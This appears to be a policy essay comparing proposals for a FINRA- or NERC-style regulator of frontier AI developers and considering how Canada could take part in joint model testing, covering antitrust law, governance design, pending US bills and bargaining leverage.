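In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Christopher Covino, an adviser on cyber policy, proposed that Congress regulate AI developers much as it regulates the grid. Covino pointed out that after the 2003 blackout, Congress had an existing industry association, rather than an agency, write the reliability rules and told FERC to supervise. Covino thought the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers cooperate on safety, could become a similar body for AI.

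Covino's argument for self-regulation was mostly political. A proposal for an agency with power over developers seemed unlikely to pass Congress, since industry had fought a California bill to create one and legislators had changed the bill drastically. Self-regulation might do better, because Republicans had sponsored a bill for a private body to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the water industry supported it. Covino conceded that water utilities have far less influence than technology giants, and that the grid's self-regulation "evolved over decades".

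That last concession matters a lot, because the Frontier Model Forum dates only from 2023.

### The FINRA plans of 2026

Most of the 2026 proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) instead of NERC. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which must belong to it to trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The two bodies are closely related, because the panel that recommended mandatory grid standards in 1997 also took its model from finance.

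*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) argued that competition keeps pushing developers to cut back on safety. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that promises by one company made little sense while its rivals raced ahead. Compulsory membership of a FINRA-style body would hold all developers to the same rules. Small changes, such as new test questions, could take effect immediately. FINRA can already make minor changes this way, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. This process would suit AI test protocols much better than a NERC ballot.

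The idea gained powerful supporters that summer. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to disable them for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body the same month, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published another in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal.

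*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the Google proposal would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

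The White House plan stalled after officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the administration and six companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors hired by a developer will be less independent than those of a Regional Entity, which a utility cannot choose or dismiss.

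### Who could change the rules

A second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), gives a fuller design. Every developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three; FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority in each group, so neither could fill the board with its allies. A charge on computing providers, who would pass it on to their customers, would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its funding.

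Thomas also compares FERC, which can order NERC to write a standard but cannot write one itself, with the SEC, which can add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. Thomas slightly overstates FERC's weakness in arguing that it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, since FERC can remand a standard with a new deadline and penalise NERC for missing it. Under Thomas's design, the AI supervisor could order a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

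Letting an American agency edit the standards would make sense within one country but would cause trouble in a body that served two. Canadian provinces accept NERC's standards partly because no American agency writes them. However, American constitutional law may require the agency to have this power. Congress cannot let a private body make binding rules unless the government keeps control of them, and some courts have suggested that this control must include the power to edit. The joint body could avoid the conflict if the American agency's edits to the common protocol applied only in the United States. The agency should edit only the duties that follow from a test result, so that the two countries' scores stay comparable.

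### Cato's objections

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that self-regulation tends to turn into federal control. The 1934 law that created the SEC let stock exchanges govern themselves but kept the government's power to intervene, which an early SEC chairman described as a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the exchanges' decisions and change their rules. The more a private body can force companies to do, the more government supervision the Constitution requires. That supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

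NERC's history only partly supports this. FERC has tightened its supervision several times, but after almost twenty years NERC still writes the standards and its Regional Entities still do most of the enforcement.

In 2024 a federal appeals court also limited FINRA's power, finding that it probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, as Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy recounts in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still objects that FINRA enforces federal law even though its officers are not appointed as the Constitution requires.

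A private joint body that could halt a model's release on its own authority would invite the same challenges, and having members chosen by Canada would make it easier to challenge. An American official would probably have to sign each halt before it could bind anyone in the United States. This could be done within a few hours if an official were always on call. NERC is less vulnerable to such challenges because its penalties take effect only after FERC has had 30 days to review them.

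The Cato Institute's alternative is a set of "mini-FINRAs". One might test for cyberattack skills under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. Private bodies would do the testing, but the government would either decide whether to fine a company or block a model, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect. Separating testing from enforcement would suit a joint body, since the NPCC and the Régie already divide the work this way in Québec. Dividing the testing by subject would be less convenient for Canada, which would have to negotiate with a different American agency on each subject. Developers might also look for the most lenient tester, a danger the article acknowledges.

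Industry influence is a separate worry. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, whereas an AI body might start with only a handful, which Hoefer thinks makes capture more likely. Thomas answers that a dozen companies are much easier to watch, because a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers. Both points seem right. With so few developers, the supervisor could notice violations more easily, but it would find it harder to resist companies whose expertise it could not replace.

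Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but would use only outside money to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. A public majority on the board may not last. FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

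Hoefer proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. In a joint body, this rule would let either country's legislature end the arrangement by failing to act. A compulsory public review every five years would put similar pressure on the body without that risk.

### Rivals making rules together

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. If five developers agreed not to release any model until it had undergone four weeks of hacking tests, a customer could claim that they had conspired to restrict supply, and a start-up could claim that they had made entering the market too expensive. The developers might win by showing that the tests were reasonable, but the risk of a lawsuit could deter them from making the agreement. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine"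 on private governance, and recommends transparent procedures and strict limits on what companies share.

Thomas explains that FINRA can coordinate rival brokerages because Congress put the arrangement into law. An AI body would need a similar exception to antitrust law. Until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. But an American exemption would not protect a developer from a claim under Canadian competition law, so a joint body would need legal protection in both countries.

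A simpler approach would be for the two governments to decide which tests must happen and for each developer to comment separately. That would leave little agreement between rivals for anyone to challenge, which is another reason to give developers an advisory role instead of a vote. Developers could still warn one another about a way past a model's safeguards, as utilities warn one another about security threats through E-ISAC, but they should keep prices, launch dates and product plans out of those exchanges.

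### Three bills for a government regulator

Many advocacy groups reject self-regulation altogether. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others urged the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

Three bills in Congress would partly do this, though none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

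| Bill | Who tests the models | What applies before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

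The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only proposal with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Sara Jacobs, introduced the outline by saying "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about twice as long as NERC and FERC needed to produce and approve the physical security standard in 2014.

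The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total included any substantial later modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that this version would have given wide powers to an official whom the commerce secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation.

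Government testing would avoid most of the antitrust problem and reduce the danger of capture, but it would make a joint body harder to run. Canada would rely on the work of American officials, and the president can now remove the heads of even independent agencies at will. Thomas sees this as a reason to prefer a private body whose board the president cannot dismiss, and that reason is even stronger for a foreign government, which has no vote in American elections.

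The verification organisations in the other two bills offer Canada a better opportunity for joint testing. If both countries licensed the same organisation, it could test a model once and report to both governments, much as the NPCC works for authorities on both sides of the border. American law would have to let the organisation share its evidence with Canada as well as its conclusion.

### Plans for more than one country

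All these plans are national, although some consider other countries. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the American body's rules without giving them a vote, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

An agreement by each country to accept the other's decisions on frontier models would suit the United States much better than Canada. If American companies made 19 of the 20 frontier models on sale in Canada, and a Canadian company made the other, Canada would have to accept 19 American decisions, and the United States would have to accept one Canadian decision.

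Nguyen and colleagues come closest to proposing a multinational body. They expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. Seats would give allies information and some influence, but Canada has more protection than its members on NERC's board, because its provinces can refuse a standard. An AI body would need to leave its partners the same power to refuse.

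### Harm without shared wires

A fault on one utility's lines can black out its neighbour within seconds, so each has a selfish reason to care how the other runs its equipment. AI developers do not share risk this way. If criminals use one company's model to attack a hospital, a rival's models keep working, and the rival may gain customers. A disaster could lead to strict laws that hurt every developer, but that threat is slower and less certain than a blackout.

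The risk of blackouts spreading from one utility to another was not enough to make them all follow voluntary rules. FirstEnergy, for example, let trees grow into its transmission lines before the 2003 blackout. The absence of a shared grid among AI developers therefore weakens the case for letting them police one another, but not the case for binding rules.

Governments do share the risk, because an attacker can use the same model against a hospital in Toronto or in Buffalo. In one respect countries are more exposed than they are on the grid, because a country cannot isolate itself from attackers while using the internet normally. Direct-current links, by contrast, helped Québec keep its power during the 2003 blackout.

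How much Canada would gain from joint decisions depends on where the harm falls. Suppose a test costs c and lowers the chance of a disaster by d, and the disaster would cost H_US in the United States and H_CA in Canada. An American regulator that counts only harm at home will require the test if

d × H_US > c

A joint body that counts the harm in both countries will require it if

d × (H_US + H_CA) > c

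Suppose a test lowers the probability of a disaster by 1 percentage point, and the disaster would cost the United States $9 billion and Canada $1 billion. The American regulator, counting only American losses, will accept a test costing up to $90 million, while the joint body will accept one costing up to $100 million. They would disagree only about tests that cost between those amounts. When a danger threatens both countries in proportion to their size, competent American testing already gives Canada most of the protection it would get from a joint decision.

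The gap widens if the danger falls mainly on Canada, as with a flaw in software that only Canadian hospitals use. It also widens if the United States learns of a danger first and protects its own systems before telling anyone else, which was reportedly the White House's motive for keeping new models from British testers in September. Canada therefore has more to gain from early warning and a right to check American tests than from a veto over releases.

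Cooperation on AI testing would also be easier to abandon, because AI has no equivalent of the shared power grid. Electricity regulators kept working together through the tariffs of 2026, but if a similar dispute ended joint AI testing, neither country would notice any immediate harm. Deadlines and access rights would have to be written into law, because officials could not count on a shared emergency to bring both sides back.

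### What a partner country could withhold

Canada owns its part of the shared grid, and American utilities depend on Canada to run that part well. Canada has no comparable leverage over AI, since most frontier developers are American. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 the United States blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Canada could not respond in kind. The United States would also have a defensible reason to keep partners out of a testing body. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and each new partner would add people and computers to protect.

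Canada's most obvious leverage is its market. American developers want to sell abroad, where they face cheaper competitors. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a safety certificate from a body that excludes allies would have little value in foreign markets.

But Canada's market is probably too small for Canada to impose testing alone. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it profit. It earns 2 per cent of its revenue in Canada, and 25 per cent in Canada, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea together. If Canada required a test that delayed one worldwide launch a year by four weeks, the developer would lose $280 million a year in profit by complying but only $200 million by leaving Canada, so it would rather leave. If all five required the test, leaving them would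 cost $2.5 billion a year, and the developer would do better to accept it.

Enforcing a joint demand with a ban would still hurt the countries that made it. Their banks and hospitals would lose tools they use to find security flaws, and some might turn to open-weight models that no government had tested before release. Washington might therefore doubt that its allies would go through with a ban. A smaller threat, such as refusing to buy untested models for government use, would be more credible.

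Canada can also offer things the United States might want. In the third joint exercise, the Canadian team worked out why a weak model looked safer in Farsi than it was. Developers would also find it easier to persuade other governments to trust an American result if Canadian auditors had confirmed it. Washington therefore has a reason to welcome Canada, though it could probably manage without Canadian help.

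Of the differences between electricity and AI, bargaining power is the most likely to make the template fail. A Canadian regulator that rejected an American test result might have no access to the model, and so no way to get a better result. NERC's combination of common standards and separate national decisions could work if American law gave partners access to models, or if enough countries made access a condition of buying them. Otherwise Canada would be an observer in an American programme, learning from it only for as long as the US government allowed.

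### Rules before the science is settled

Engineers had been writing operating guides for the grid for more than forty years before the standards became binding. In finance, according to Hoefer, Congress did not generally require brokerages to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, almost fifty years after the SEC was founded. AI testing has had only a few years to develop, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models quickly reach the top scores on a benchmark, which then stops being useful. Testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model soon after its certification.

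The grid regime suggests that imperfect binding rules can be worth having before the science is mature, if someone has a duty to improve them. FERC ordered changes to most of the first standards when it approved them, and NERC is still revising its cybersecurity rules.

Most of those cybersecurity rules require actions that an auditor can verify, such as installing a patch. A joint body should likewise start by making procedures binding. Developers would have to provide access, run the required tests, keep complete logs and report uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying individual models, and saying openly that early results are provisional.

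The body could add a pass mark for a particular danger once tests for that danger gave consistent results. For example, it might wait until American and Canadian teams, working separately, had produced scores within five percentage points of each other on three consecutive models. Keeping chance differences that small would take hundreds of tasks per model, so the standard would be expensive to meet. Hacking tests could probably meet it first because they have clear end points.

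Agreement between the teams would not be enough for biological tests. Both teams might get the same score on a set of expert questions that is a poor measure of whether a novice could make a weapon. Until researchers have compared such scores with results from harmless laboratory work, the body should send the scores to both governments as evidence and let officials decide what precautions to take.

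The science of AI testing is immature, which changes what the first rules should cover, but the template still applies. Keeping every rule voluntary until the science matures would also be risky, as NERC's reliance on cold-weather guidelines showed.
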